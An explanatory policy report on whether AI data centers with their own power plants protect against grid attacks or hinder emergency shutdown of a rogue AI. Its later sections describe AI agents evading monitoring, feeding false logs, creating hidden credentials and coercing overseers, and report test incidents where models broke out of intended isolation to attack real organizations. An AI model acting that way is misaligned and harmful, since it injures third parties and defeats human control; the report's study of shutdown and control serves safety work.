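# Grid-independent AI data centers: protection against attack or obstacle to emergency shutdown

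## How an AI data center is powered and where that power can be cut

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of specialized chips that train and run AI models. Most draw their electricity from the public grid, but a growing number in the United States generate their own, and some of those can run without the grid. A saboteur could not stop these sites by blacking out the region, and an official who wanted to shut down a dangerous AI system inside one might not be able to do so by having the electric utility cut the power.

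Security writers mostly worry about sabotage. In *Data Centers at Risk*, Amoah, Bazilian and colleagues (2025) warn that when the supply chains behind data centers falter, computing slows and the US military's command and control suffers. By contrast, in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that US authorities could not lawfully cut the power to a runaway AI system fast enough. One reason they give is on-site backup power, which kept data centers running in two recent events after they lost grid power.

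The industry uses the following terms loosely. In this report, on-site generation means power plants on or beside the campus that serve it directly as its main supply. Backup power means the batteries and generators that take over when the main supply fails. A grid-independent site is a data center that can run at or near full load for days or longer while disconnected from the public grid. A site with enough diesel could meet this definition on backup power alone, but the debate is about sites with their own power plants.

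### From the fuel to the chip

On a large campus with a gas plant, a grid connection, batteries and diesel generators, electricity can reach the chips by several routes, and somebody can interrupt each of them.

One way to cut the power is to shut off the gas supply. The pipeline company can close a valve within minutes, though the generators will run a little longer on the gas still under pressure in the pipe. Whether they can keep running after that depends on what backup the developer has bought. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the usual precautions: a second, independent feed, a store of liquefied gas, or engines that can burn another fuel. One planned campus has contracted for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, enough for about 750 megawatts (MW) of engines.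 At that rate, a gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) of engines would burn 200 million cubic feet a day, so running for a week without the pipeline would take a very large tank or steady deliveries by truck. Some Texas developers now lay their own connecting pipe, so outsiders can shut off the gas only at valves upstream of it.

The gas feeds turbines, piston engines or fuel cells. A plant operator can shut down any one of these in seconds, but a campus may have hundreds. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, uses more than five hundred engines of 4.25 MW each, so losing a few would barely reduce its power. To stop them all, someone has to use the plant's control system or cut off its fuel. The person at those controls may not work for the AI company or even for the data center. Firms such as VoltaGrid build and run the plant and sell the power under long contracts that commit them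 to keeping the power on.

Grid power reaches the campus through a substation, where the utility can cut it off by opening a circuit breaker. The breaker acts in a fraction of a second, though the phone calls to arrange the shutoff take longer. The campus can then run only what it can power itself. In the summer of 2025, a fire knocked out a substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the country's densest cluster of data centers, and the data centers that the substation served ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*, which cites the state's environmental regulator.

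Power from the grid and the on-site plant comes together at the campus switchgear, the cabinets of heavy breakers that distribute it to the buildings. The data center's staff control the breakers and can disconnect a building from both supplies within seconds. The computers may keep running even then, because the backup equipment further down the line responds to any loss of voltage, whether caused by a storm or a deliberate cut.

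The first backup in a power failure is the uninterruptible power supply, a battery system that carries the load until the generators start. It responds in under a second, according to Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts*, and typically lasts for minutes. Staff can switch it off at its output, but the utility cannot. On a campus with its own gas plant, batteries are part of the main supply as well as the reserve, because they also smooth out swings in demand. Thousands of chips training one model start and pause together, and at Colossus 1, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's company xAI, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Gas turbines there developed cracks, according to Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026), and xAI installed batteries to absorb the swings.

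Then the backup generators start, usually within a minute, and run until the diesel runs out. Staff can shut them down at the machine. An outsider can only stop fuel deliveries, which is too slow in an emergency because the tanks commonly hold enough diesel for a day or more. Even sites with their own gas plants keep diesel generators. When the turbines at a small off-grid data center in Virginia went down for 24 hours in July 2026, the site ran on its diesel generators.

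The last place to cut power is the rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. The chips then stop almost at once, because only small capacitors store any energy beyond this point. But *Off-Grid Data Centers*, a guide for developers by the law firm Troutman, reports that AI racks now draw 50 to 100 kilowatts each, so a gigawatt of computing fills at least 10,000 racks, too many to unplug by hand. A direct disconnect, a switch at the site that stops the computers at once whatever supplies remain, therefore has to either open the circuits between the batteries and the racks or trip the backup equipment together with the main supply.

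The points where power can be cut quickly and reliably are therefore inside the data center site. Outsiders control only the points near the fuel supply and the grid, where a cut has a slow or uncertain effect.

### Four ways to connect a site

The effect of opening a utility's breaker depends on how the site is connected to the grid. Islanding means separating a site from the grid while its own generation keeps it running.

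| Arrangement | If the utility opens its breaker | If gas deliveries stop |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-fed with backup | Batteries take over, then diesel until the fuel runs out | The site stays on grid power |
| Grid-fed with on-site generation, unable to island | The site's own plant usually trips too, leaving only backup power | The grid carries as much as the connection allows |
| Able to island | The site's own plant carries on | The grid carries as much as the connection allows |
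| Never connected | There is no breaker to open | Stored fuel, then backup power |

The last three rows are all "behind the meter", the phrase that most news stories use. It means only that the equipment is on the customer's side of the utility's meter, so readers can learn little from it about what happens in an outage. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000 MW data center. If it has 250 MW of its own generation, it imports the other 750 MW at full load, and a utility that opens the breaker cuts off most of its power. If the same data center has a 1,200 MW plant and a grid connection limited to 250 MW, it can run at full load without the utility.

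Islanding takes more than generating capacity, though. A plant on the grid also relies on the grid for inertia and fault current. Inertia comes from the mass of all the spinning generators and resists sudden changes in frequency. Fault current is the surge that lets a breaker detect a short circuit and open. An islanded plant has to provide both itself. Engines and turbines can supply five to ten times their rated current during a fault, while batteries, solar panels and fuel cells supply roughly 1.2 to 2 times theirs, so a site that relies on them needs extra equipment. A campus could have plenty of its own capacity and still lose power when the grid fails, and a press release that gives only the capacity does not show whether it would.

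In an in-between case, which SemiAnalysis calls "export-only", the plant feeds the data center and sells its surplus, but the site is not allowed to draw power from the grid. Opening the utility's breaker therefore doesn't reduce the site's supply, but it does remove the grid's steadying effect, so the plant must suddenly keep the power stable by itself.

Sites can move between these arrangements. Colossus 1 began off-grid and has since connected to the grid. Many developers plan to do the same, using on-site generation until the utility connects them and keeping it as backup afterwards. A later grid connection does not necessarily let the utility shut a site down, since the on-site generators may well remain.

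Not all large AI sites are moving toward independence from the grid. Microsoft says it chose the location of its Fairwater site in Atlanta for its resilient utility power, which let it omit on-site generation and uninterruptible power supplies for the AI chips. If so, opening the utility's breaker would stop those chips immediately.

### Why companies build their own supply, and how much

Developers build their own power plants mainly to avoid the wait for a grid connection. Approval can take as long as a decade, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In it, an analyst at the consultancy BloombergNEF calls speed the biggest motivator. Liam Denning, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times, puts the usual wait at perhaps four years or more, against about 18 months for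 on-site power. The plant is also a small expense compared with the revenue it makes possible. SemiAnalysis estimates that a power plant for a gigawatt of computing costs around $5 billion, and that selling the use of AI models from that gigawatt can bring in $100 billion a year, so about 20 days of revenue would cover the plant's cost.

None of these accounts mentions protection from attack as a motive. If the new sites turn out to be hard to switch off from outside, that will be a side effect of developers' impatience to get them running.

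Leaving the grid also does not make a site more reliable in ordinary times. Holbrook and colleagues measured average US grid availability at about 99.93%, or about six hours of outage a year. Off-grid projects plan for 99% to 99.9%, which allows between three and a half days and nine hours. To do better, they must install spare generators that mostly sit idle, so many still want a grid connection eventually. The head of Joule, which is building an off-grid campus in Utah, told a conference that its customers want a grid hookup as a "safety net", even five years or more from now, Latitude Media reported.

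Estimates of planned capacity vary widely depending on what they include. In the newest figures, from October 2026, developers were planning more than 100 gas plants at US data centers, with over 115 GW of capacity. Only 4.9 GW was operating and 15.8 GW was under construction. In the middle of the year, Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* counted 59 data centers with about 90 GW planned and 2 GW operating, and forecast roughly 3 GW operating by the end of December. His firm, Cleanview, also supplied the October figures for operating plants, so either construction has gone faster than he forecast or the count now covers more.

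Most of that capacity is weak evidence of grid independence, since it includes plants that will share the load with the grid. A more useful count covers only projects with on-site power as the primary supply. In July 2026, Occam Edge, which analyzes infrastructure risk, was tracking 12 of them, with about 10.6 GW of announced capacity, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*. This count is still a rough guide, because a primary supply may not be able to carry the full load alone.

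Forecasters disagree about how much on-site power new US data centers will use over the rest of the decade. Haubert (2026), in *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*, reports an estimate by the energy data firm Enverus that on-site power will serve 22.5 GW of new US data center demand from 2026 to 2030, about 36% of the total. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expect it to power well over half of new US data centers from 2028. Both forecasts cover only new data centers, and the grid still powers most existing computing.

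### Surviving an outage and stopping on purpose

People who argue about these sites tend to treat two questions as one: whether the computers keep running when an outside supply fails, and whether someone can deliberately stop them. The first can be measured by outage tolerance, which is how long a site keeps computing after it loses an outside supply such as grid power, fuel or a chip license (a permission that some proposed chips would have to renew to keep working). The second can be measured by run-on time, which is how long a site keeps computing after someone decides to stop it.

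A campus with a month of fuel has a very long outage tolerance, but its run-on time is a few seconds if its staff have a working direct disconnect and are willing to use it. A grid-fed site with no batteries has almost no outage tolerance, but it could run on for days if the staff refuse to stop and the utility waits for a court order.

Run-on time depends on outage tolerance only when the sole way to stop a site is to withhold a supply it needs from outside. Run-on time is then the time the supplier takes to act plus the outage tolerance, so every extra day of fuel that protects the site from a blockade also delays a deliberate shutdown.

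Under Texas law, the state's grid operator can have large users cut their consumption or switch to their own backup power during a grid emergency. Either step reduces demand on the grid, but a data center that switches to backup power keeps computing.

The reason to shut down an AI data center in an emergency is loss of control, a situation in which human oversight no longer constrains an AI system and serious harm may follow. This is close to the definition that Colgan and colleagues take from Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organization RAND. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The broader definition fits better here because, under the narrower one, a system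 that somebody could easily stop by opening a breaker would not count as out of control.

An emergency shutdown means quickly and deliberately stopping the computing at a site because of what an AI system there is doing. It doesn't have to involve the electricity supply. According to the German broadcaster DW, the "kill switch" that some US politicians have proposed would have the company disable or throttle technical processes. Colgan and colleagues list the options in order of escalation. The developer watches for trouble, then cuts the system's network access and credentials, then shuts down the model. If that fails, the data center's operator can shut down the facility, or authorities can try to make network providers disconnect it. The last resort is cutting grid power, which is the most disruptive and least precise option. Shutting down the facility requires an operator who is willing,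 reachable and not compromised. Cutting grid power depends on the utility and is less effective the more backup power the site has.

Both stop only the machines at that site. Powerful AI systems run across many computers, and there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it, so a system could operate from many sites that are smaller and less visible than the campus where it was trained. Colgan and colleagues therefore argue for a power cutoff only for a moderately dangerous system that runs on hardware someone has located and that cannot set itself up elsewhere before the order arrives.

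## The case for AI data centers that keep running when the grid is attacked

Security writers point out that government agencies, armed forces and the companies that run power and water systems increasingly rely on AI. This AI runs in data centers, most of which get their power from the public grid. So an enemy who could black out the right region could disable the AI, and whatever depends on it, without attacking the data centers themselves.

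*Securing the Stack* (June 2026), from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, makes this argument most fully. Its central term is "continuity of compute", which means that AI data centers keep operating through a disruption, whether caused by an enemy or an accident.

### How much depends on AI, and how exposed the grid is

The American Security Project counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in the public sector, where the AI's output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects citizens or national security. It also says that 60% of the operators of US critical infrastructure have adopted AI. These figures measure adoption, and don't show how many of these agencies and operators could manage without AI for a week.

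Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the US military runs some of its work on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, including its use of Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence functions. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that AWS also hosts the US military's Maven Smart System and that Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield management system on the public cloud. An outage at a commercial data center could therefore affect soldiers in the field, as Amoah and colleagues fear.

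The main evidence that the grid is exposed is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. It specializes in breaking into utilities' control systems in peacetime and staying there to do damage later. According to the American Security Project, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported in February 2024 that China had kept access to American energy, water, transportation and communications networks for at least five years, aiming to disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. The FBI identified about 200 compromised organizations. One was a small municipal utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, where the hackers remained for ten months.

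All of this is evidence of access, and none of the US cases in *Securing the Stack* involved a blackout. The closest is a November 2023 attack on the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, where Iranian hackers took over a controller and forced staff to run the system by hand. So there is good evidence that China wants to be able to turn off American utilities, but much less evidence of how long it could keep them off.

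The length of a blackout matters because nearly every data center can already survive a short one. In July 2026, almost 4,000 MW of data center load in Virginia dropped off the grid after a fault and switched to backup generation, according to PJM, the regional grid operator. A gas plant on the campus improves on diesel backup only if the blackout continues after the tanks run out and trucks can no longer refill them. That is more likely in a large blackout, when hospitals, water plants and other data centers need diesel at the same time.

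Thin reserves make the grid easier to bring down. In December 2025, PJM for the first time failed to secure enough committed supply, falling about 6.6 GW short of the reserve it needed for 2027 and 2028. The American Security Project also warns that hackers could use data centers against the grid by manipulating when computing jobs start and stop. This could make a single facility's demand jump or drop by more than 100 MW, which might set off failures across the network. A campus disconnected from the grid can't harm it this way, but its own turbines would have to absorb the swings.

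### What the security writers propose

The American Security Project wants the president to designate AI data centers as the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. CISA would then oversee the sector, with minimum security standards and mandatory incident reports. In August, the advocacy group ARI (2026) called for a similar step for the whole AI sector, arguing that no company can defend alone against weaknesses it shares with others.

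The American Security Project also proposes a permanent body to coordinate the agencies responsible for water, energy, communications and data centers. It would map which services depend on which and run joint exercises with friendly hackers as the attackers. Finally, the think tank wants faster permits for new power supply, so that companies can build spare data centers.

The think tank puts the cost at $500 billion or more for "AI compute generation" by 2030, beyond current projections, plus $2 billion for physical and cyber defenses. Neither number deserves much weight, because the first rests on a Bain & Company report about meeting the demand for computing and the second on a broker's guide to what data centers cost. But the think tank would spend about 250 times as much on extra capacity as on guarding what exists, which shows that it expects protection to come mainly from extra capacity.

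*Securing the Stack* does not recommend that data centers leave the grid. A reader could accept all its claims about continuity of compute and conclude that the country needs a stronger grid and more sites connected to it. An argument for on-site generation must also show that the grid can't be made secure enough or that securing it would take too long.

### What US policy asks for

President Trump made that further argument, but only for a limited set of sites, in Executive Order 14299 of May 23, 2025. According to the order, published in the Federal Register as *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), AI computing at military installations and national laboratories needs power that "cannot be disrupted by external threats or grid failures". To supply it with nuclear power, the Army must start a reactor at a domestic base by the end of September 2028,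 and the Energy Department should aim to have one running at one of its own sites by late November 2027. Reactors suit the purpose because they typically run for a year or more between refuelings, so an enemy can't stop one quickly by cutting off its fuel.

The order tells the Energy Secretary to "initiate the process for designating" AI data centers at or working with Energy Department facilities as critical defense facilities, in whole or in part and "where appropriate". It does not itself give any data center that status. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Deploys Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025) uses stronger wording, describing the order as directing the secretary "to designate" them. If a data center gets the status, the equipment that powers it counts as defense critical electric infrastructure. This includes non-nuclear plants,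 so a gas plant beside an AI campus on Energy Department land could qualify. An ordinary commercial campus in Texas could not get the status unless it operated in coordination with the department.

Two months later the White House (2025) published its AI Action Plan, which emphasizes the grid. The plan calls the grid "a cornerstone of national security" and proposes to keep existing power plants from closing early, connect reliable new ones quickly and draw on backup generators during peak demand. It would also open federal land to data centers and their power plants, but the stated reason is to speed up construction.

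The plan treats protection from attack as a separate matter, mainly for military and intelligence work. It calls for technical standards for high-security data centers that could withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". As of June 2026, nobody had produced these standards, according to the American Security Project. Under the plan, the Defense Department would also negotiate priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. If the department succeeds, it will have a strong interest in keeping ordinary commercial data centers running through a war.

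### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. RUSI describes this as the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. The American Security Project says all three sites were struck, but *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that AWS said only the two in the UAE were "directly struck".

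The attack supports the claim that states now regard data centers as targets. An Iranian news agency said the Bahrain strike was meant to find out how the facilities supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. RUSI doubts that Iran knew whether the site was running any military work, and suggests that Iran also wanted to scare off investors and disrupt daily life. Banking, payment and delivery apps did fail across the region.

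As evidence for on-site power, though, the strikes are poor. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power delivery and water damage from putting out fires. At one of the UAE sites the fire department cut the power to the building and to its generators, according to an AWS notice in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. A gas plant on the campus would have been no use while firefighters were keeping the power off. (The episode also bears on emergency shutdown. People from outside the company stopped a data center, backup power included, once they were on the site.)

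In September AWS concluded that it could not restore data stored only in one of its three UAE availability zones, which are separate clusters of data centers within a region. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

On-site generation might even make a site easier to disable from the air. Cooling units, generators and gas turbines stand in the open, and Kahn points out that an attacker can take a data center offline by hitting them without touching the server halls. The remedies proposed since the strikes would protect the whole site. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has raised the idea of missile defense for data centers in the Middle East, and the UAE is considering putting them underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

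Defenders of on-site power reasonably reply that data centers in Virginia face different threats from those in the Gulf. A missile attack on the US mainland would be an open act of war. A cyberattack on the grid is cheaper and easier to deny, and it could affect every data center in a region at once. On-site power addresses this second kind of attack, which may be the more likely one in the US.

But this leaves out attackers who are already in the country. The American Security Project thinks Americans are more likely than foreign states to physically attack domestic data centers, and reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have launched homemade explosives at generators and other exposed power equipment. A large gas plant adds to the equipment they could attack.

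### Gas, water and ordinary breakdowns

A campus with its own gas plant still depends on gas from outside. The organizations that Volt Typhoon compromised included thirteen gas pipeline operators, so hackers who could black out a region might be able to interrupt its gas as well. A blackout can also interrupt the gas supply without any hacking of the pipeline, since some pipelines use electric compressors.

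Developers can buy backup for the gas supply, but sometimes they can't get the first pipeline approved. In July 2026 New Mexico's top land official rejected the pipeline meant to supply the fuel cells at Project Jupiter, Oracle's planned 2.5 GW campus. The rejection could contribute to a delay of years, according to Axios.

Water is another weak point. The largest data centers use up to 5 million gallons a day, mainly for cooling, and without cooling, chips have to stop within minutes even if they have power. The American Security Project notes that most of the water systems serving the big clusters are municipal utilities (as Aliquippa's was) or rural cooperatives, with outdated control systems and very few IT staff.

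Critics also object that isolated power plants break down more often than the grid does. They cite Vantage VA2, the off-grid site in Sterling, Virginia, whose turbines failed for 24 hours in July 2026. Cleanview's *Vantage VA2* lists eight gas turbines of 16.5 MW each, for 96 MW of computing equipment. That is roughly one turbine more than the site needs once cooling is included, so losing one should not have caused an outage. The failure must have affected several turbines or equipment they share.

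Vantage, the owner, told local television only that the power had failed, according to Northern Virginia Magazine's *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution*. The state's environmental regulator told a neighbor who complained about the fumes that it had no authority to stop the generators in an emergency.

When the turbines failed, VA2's backup took over as it should, and neither Axios nor Northern Virginia Magazine reports any interruption to the computing. But the case shows how few layers of supply an off-grid site has. Without the turbines, VA2 had only its diesel generators, whereas a site that also had a grid connection could have used the grid first.

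Off-grid projects plan for more downtime than the grid's average of about six hours a year. Leaving aside backup power, a site that leaves the grid has roughly 3 to 80 extra hours of downtime a year but avoids grid blackouts. An attack might black out the region for a week but leave the site's plant and gas supply working. By rough arithmetic, leaving the grid would then reduce expected downtime if the yearly chance of such an attack were above about 1.6% for the best off-grid plants, or nearly 50% for the worst.

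Defenders can object that this calculation values every hour of computing equally, when an hour in the first week of a war may be worth far more than an hour in peacetime. That's true, and it lowers the break-even point.

Their better reply is that a data center can keep its grid connection and build the plant as well. If the grid is down 0.07% of the time and the plant 1% of the time, and the two fail independently, both will be down together for about four minutes a year. The real figure would be higher, because the two supplies share switchgear and because islanding can itself go wrong. But it could be many times higher and still be well below the six hours a year that the grid alone is down.

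The reliability objection is strong against sites that never connect to the grid but weak against sites that can island. Vantage, which owns VA2, seems to agree. It built off-grid because the wait for a connection could be as long as seven years, and it intends to replace the turbines with utility power when it can. That would make VA2 dependent on the grid, which is what worries security writers, unless Vantage kept some turbines in reserve.

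### Moving the work somewhere else

The AWS customers who fared best after the Gulf strikes were those who could move to other regions. AWS says most have resumed operations there by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. Having several data centers close together did not offer the same protection. AWS places a region's availability zones within 100 kilometers of one another, and according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*, the strikes exposed the limits of that design when an attacker can destroy several facilities in one region.

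Backup copies of a system at a distant site protect against more than on-site power does, because they remain available whether the first site loses electricity, gas or water or is physically damaged. The American Security Project recommends them for the most extreme threats, with important systems spread over sites that may be hundreds of miles apart.

Space for a backup site is hard to find because only about 1% of US data center capacity is available at any time. A company that wants a standby site for a gigawatt campus therefore has to build most of it, including the chips, and leave it partly idle. A power plant for the original campus is much cheaper. Data residency rules, which require certain data to stay in its home country, can also force some customers to choose between a fine for keeping a backup abroad and the risk of losing everything at home, as described in TeleGeography's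 *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

These limits matter less for the work that most needs to continue. A military intelligence tool or an emergency dispatch system uses AI models that are already trained, so it needs relatively little hardware and can move to another site if it has priority there. The AI Action Plan would arrange that priority for the Defense Department. A large training run is much harder to move, but it can usually stop and resume later from its last saved state. Stopping would be expensive for the company but wouldn't endanger anyone relying on the AI.

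This remedy would fail if an attack hit many regions at once, because the standby sites would lose power too. Spreading the work also has a safety drawback, because people who want to stop an AI system would have more sites to shut down.

### When on-site power is the right remedy

On-site power is most useful in a blackout that outlasts a data center's diesel supply and covers so much of the country that its work can't be moved elsewhere. A simultaneous cyberattack on several regional grids at the start of a war over Taiwan could cause such a blackout, and Volt Typhoon's intrusions look like preparation for an attack of this kind. The best-protected site would have its own power plant, a grid connection, the ability to run while disconnected from the grid, and enough stored fuel to keep running if it lost its pipeline.

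An enemy who can get inside the data center doesn't need to attack the grid. In 2024, Ukrainian hackers claimed to have virtually destroyed a data center used by the Russian military by attacking through the network. Industry surveys cited by the American Security Project find that insiders cause five times as many breaches as outsiders. ARI worries that malicious code could spread through AI infrastructure while everything seems to be working well.

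On-site generation may add to these risks, because a power plant has its own control systems. The American Security Project notes that data centers already buy their power and cooling controls from a few vendors with opaque supply chains, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University argue that building more power plants won't secure AI unless the components are secure too. An attacker who gained access to the plant's control systems could turn it off, and the same is true of any emergency switch.

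How much to spend on keeping a site running through an outage depends on what the site does. The case is strongest for computers that the armed forces or emergency services would need during a long national blackout, and the 2025 order on reactors is aimed at roughly this type of site. The case is much weaker for a campus that mainly trains new models, because a blackout would just delay its work. Some writers would prefer such a campus to stay exposed so that rival states can deter one another by threatening sabotage. Yet on-site power is going to campuses that can't get a grid connection soon enough, regardless of the work they do.

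## The case for AI data centers that outsiders can switch off

A power plant that keeps a data center campus running when an enemy cuts the grid also keeps it running when its own government orders a blackout. This worries people who study loss of control, because cutting the electricity is the last resort for stopping an AI system that no longer responds to humans. A capable system might get around a password, a filter or an instruction to stop, but its chips can't compute without power.

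Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases an emergency framework partly on this idea. Gruetzemacher argues that people don't have to outsmart a superintelligent system if they design their defenses around physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. One such defense is a way for humans to quickly shut down energy infrastructure by physical means.

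That is a reason to have a switch, but not necessarily to give it to outsiders. A data center's staff can already open the breakers in seconds, so a switch held by outsiders only matters if the staff won't or can't act. They may be unwilling because a shutdown would lose the company sales and the evidence of danger may be ambiguous. The AI system may also have deceived them by falsifying the data they rely on, or taken over the accounts and tools they would use to stop it. According to DW, the "kill switch" that some US politicians have proposed would work through the AI company itself, so it wouldn't solve this problem.

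### Six rungs and how each can fail

Colgan and colleagues give the most detailed account of when an outsider would need to cut the power. They also describe how each of their escalating responses can fail.

| Response | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch for trouble | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
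| 2. Disconnect the system and revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The data center's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force network providers to cut off the site | Internet carriers and exchanges, or the owner of a shared data center | Authorities must reach many private firms, and one missed connection is a problem |
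| 6. Cut grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

There is already some evidence of failure on the first two rungs. Colgan and colleagues cite signs that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) can get around monitoring in tests, and cases in which agents have used credentials their operators didn't know about.

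A power cut matters only when the first five rungs fail, and the paper gives four ways this could happen. The developer could have commercial or legal reasons not to act. It could be unable to act because the system is operating autonomously. The system's credentials and monitoring could be turned against the people who rely on them. Or the people responsible could take too long to agree that they have lost control.

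Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI system could itself cause the early responses to an emergency to fail. It could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, feed them false monitoring data, or compromise the IT that carries the order. A system that can do one of these things can probably do several, so the failures may not be independent. If each of the first five responses failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all five would fail in one emergency out of 100,000, but the true chance could be much closer to one in ten. This is the best reason to have a last resort that doesn't depend on the same people and computers as the earlier responses.

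Giving an outsider the switch would clearly help if the developer were unwilling to use it. If the developer were deceived, it would help only if the outsider had independent evidence, such as complaints from victims, because a regulator who relied on the company's logs would be deceived too. It might not speed up agreement, since it adds another party who has to be convinced.

### A rented agent in a shared building

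Colgan and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how the early responses could fail. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model for private use and fine-tunes it (trains it further) for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on rented machines in a colocation data center, a building that many customers share. The license restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or its hardware, so the developer can't shut the agent down.

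Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, until nobody has a complete list of them. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders can. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong because the agent feeds it false logs.

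This agent is hard to stop even if it is no smarter than people. The developer understands the model but can't reach it, and the firm that can reach it doesn't know what the agent is doing. The building's owner could switch off the machines, but has no obvious reason to suspect a customer who pays its bills.

The paper argues that power cuts are useful only in a middle range of danger, which is why it uses this case. Ordinary means are enough for a less dangerous system. In a civilizational emergency, officials might quickly disregard the legal and organizational obstacles that the paper describes.

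Some people doubt that this middle range exists, because AI systems might improve so fast that the first one to pose a serious threat would be impossible to resist. *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI*, a forum post, takes that view seriously but argues that AI abilities are uneven, so a rogue system could be very dangerous in some respects and still have weaknesses that people could exploit. That seems right for now, though the range will shrink if the weaknesses disappear faster than people learn to respond.

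The case has limited relevance to giant gas-powered campuses. The agent runs on rented hardware in a shared building, which probably takes its power from the grid and has diesel for emergencies. Cutting the power to that building would also shut down other customers' computers. A campus with its own gas plant matters more for AI systems that need an enormous amount of hardware, either for training or to run very many copies at once. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, another forum post, similarly argues that control over energy is most useful where dangerous AI depends on large, concentrated and visible infrastructure.

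### What else a shutdown would need

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, lists 35 measures that governments could use to halt dangerous AI and grades how ready each one is. Controls at the data center itself, including switches that disable the chips, get the top grade, which means they face no technological hurdle. Restrictions built into the chips and restrictions that rely on software get the lowest grade, and the researchers think the software ones may be easier to subvert. These grades support the preference for a switch at the site, but they don't cover whether companies or governments would agree to install one.

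The same list shows that a switch is useful only if much else is in place. Authorities must know where the chips are. Barnett and colleagues say that methods for tracking shipments and inspecting data centers are ready to use, but chips that securely report their own location are not. The researchers also suggest concentrating AI chips in a small number of registered data centers, the opposite of what the American Security Project recommends for surviving an attack. A gigawatt campus has one advantage here over rented space in a shared building, because its location is well known.

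RAND's work on preparedness is mainly about the people who would have to respond. According to Gruetzemacher, the report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues emphasizes organizational readiness and coordination between the parties involved, and another 2025 RAND paper, by Boudreaux and colleagues, outlines the institutions a response would require.

Gruetzemacher's own contribution matches the response to the kind of emergency. If people lose control by accident, for instance because many AI systems interact too fast for anyone to supervise, automatic circuit breakers should stop the systems, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. If an AI system is actively working against its operators, people should escalate step by step. The most severe step is to shut down critical infrastructure, including power, and accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse.

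A switch for a single campus belongs much lower on that scale. It is also one of the few cases where on-site generation makes a power cut easier to justify, because stopping a gas plant that serves only the data center doesn't black out anyone else.

### What ended the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several organizations disclosed that AI models had attacked real systems on the internet during tests. These incidents give some idea of how well the early responses work.

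In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models. In each, the company had given a model a "capture the flag" exercise, which involved breaking into a fictional organization's computers and finding a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but the model continued and was preparing another package when its session timed out.

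Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to its fictional target's. It downloaded user records, deleted an account, and stopped when the company's system no longer responded.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept it running. In the meantime, it broke into another organization's machine. It stopped only when it had used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process.

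In the remaining incident, an internal research model's target machine was set to switch off after 24 hours. When it did, the model searched for it and ended up on the public internet. The model broke into unrelated companies' systems, then recognized that one of them was real and ended the attack. Anthropic doubts that it would reliably stop. When its researchers reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

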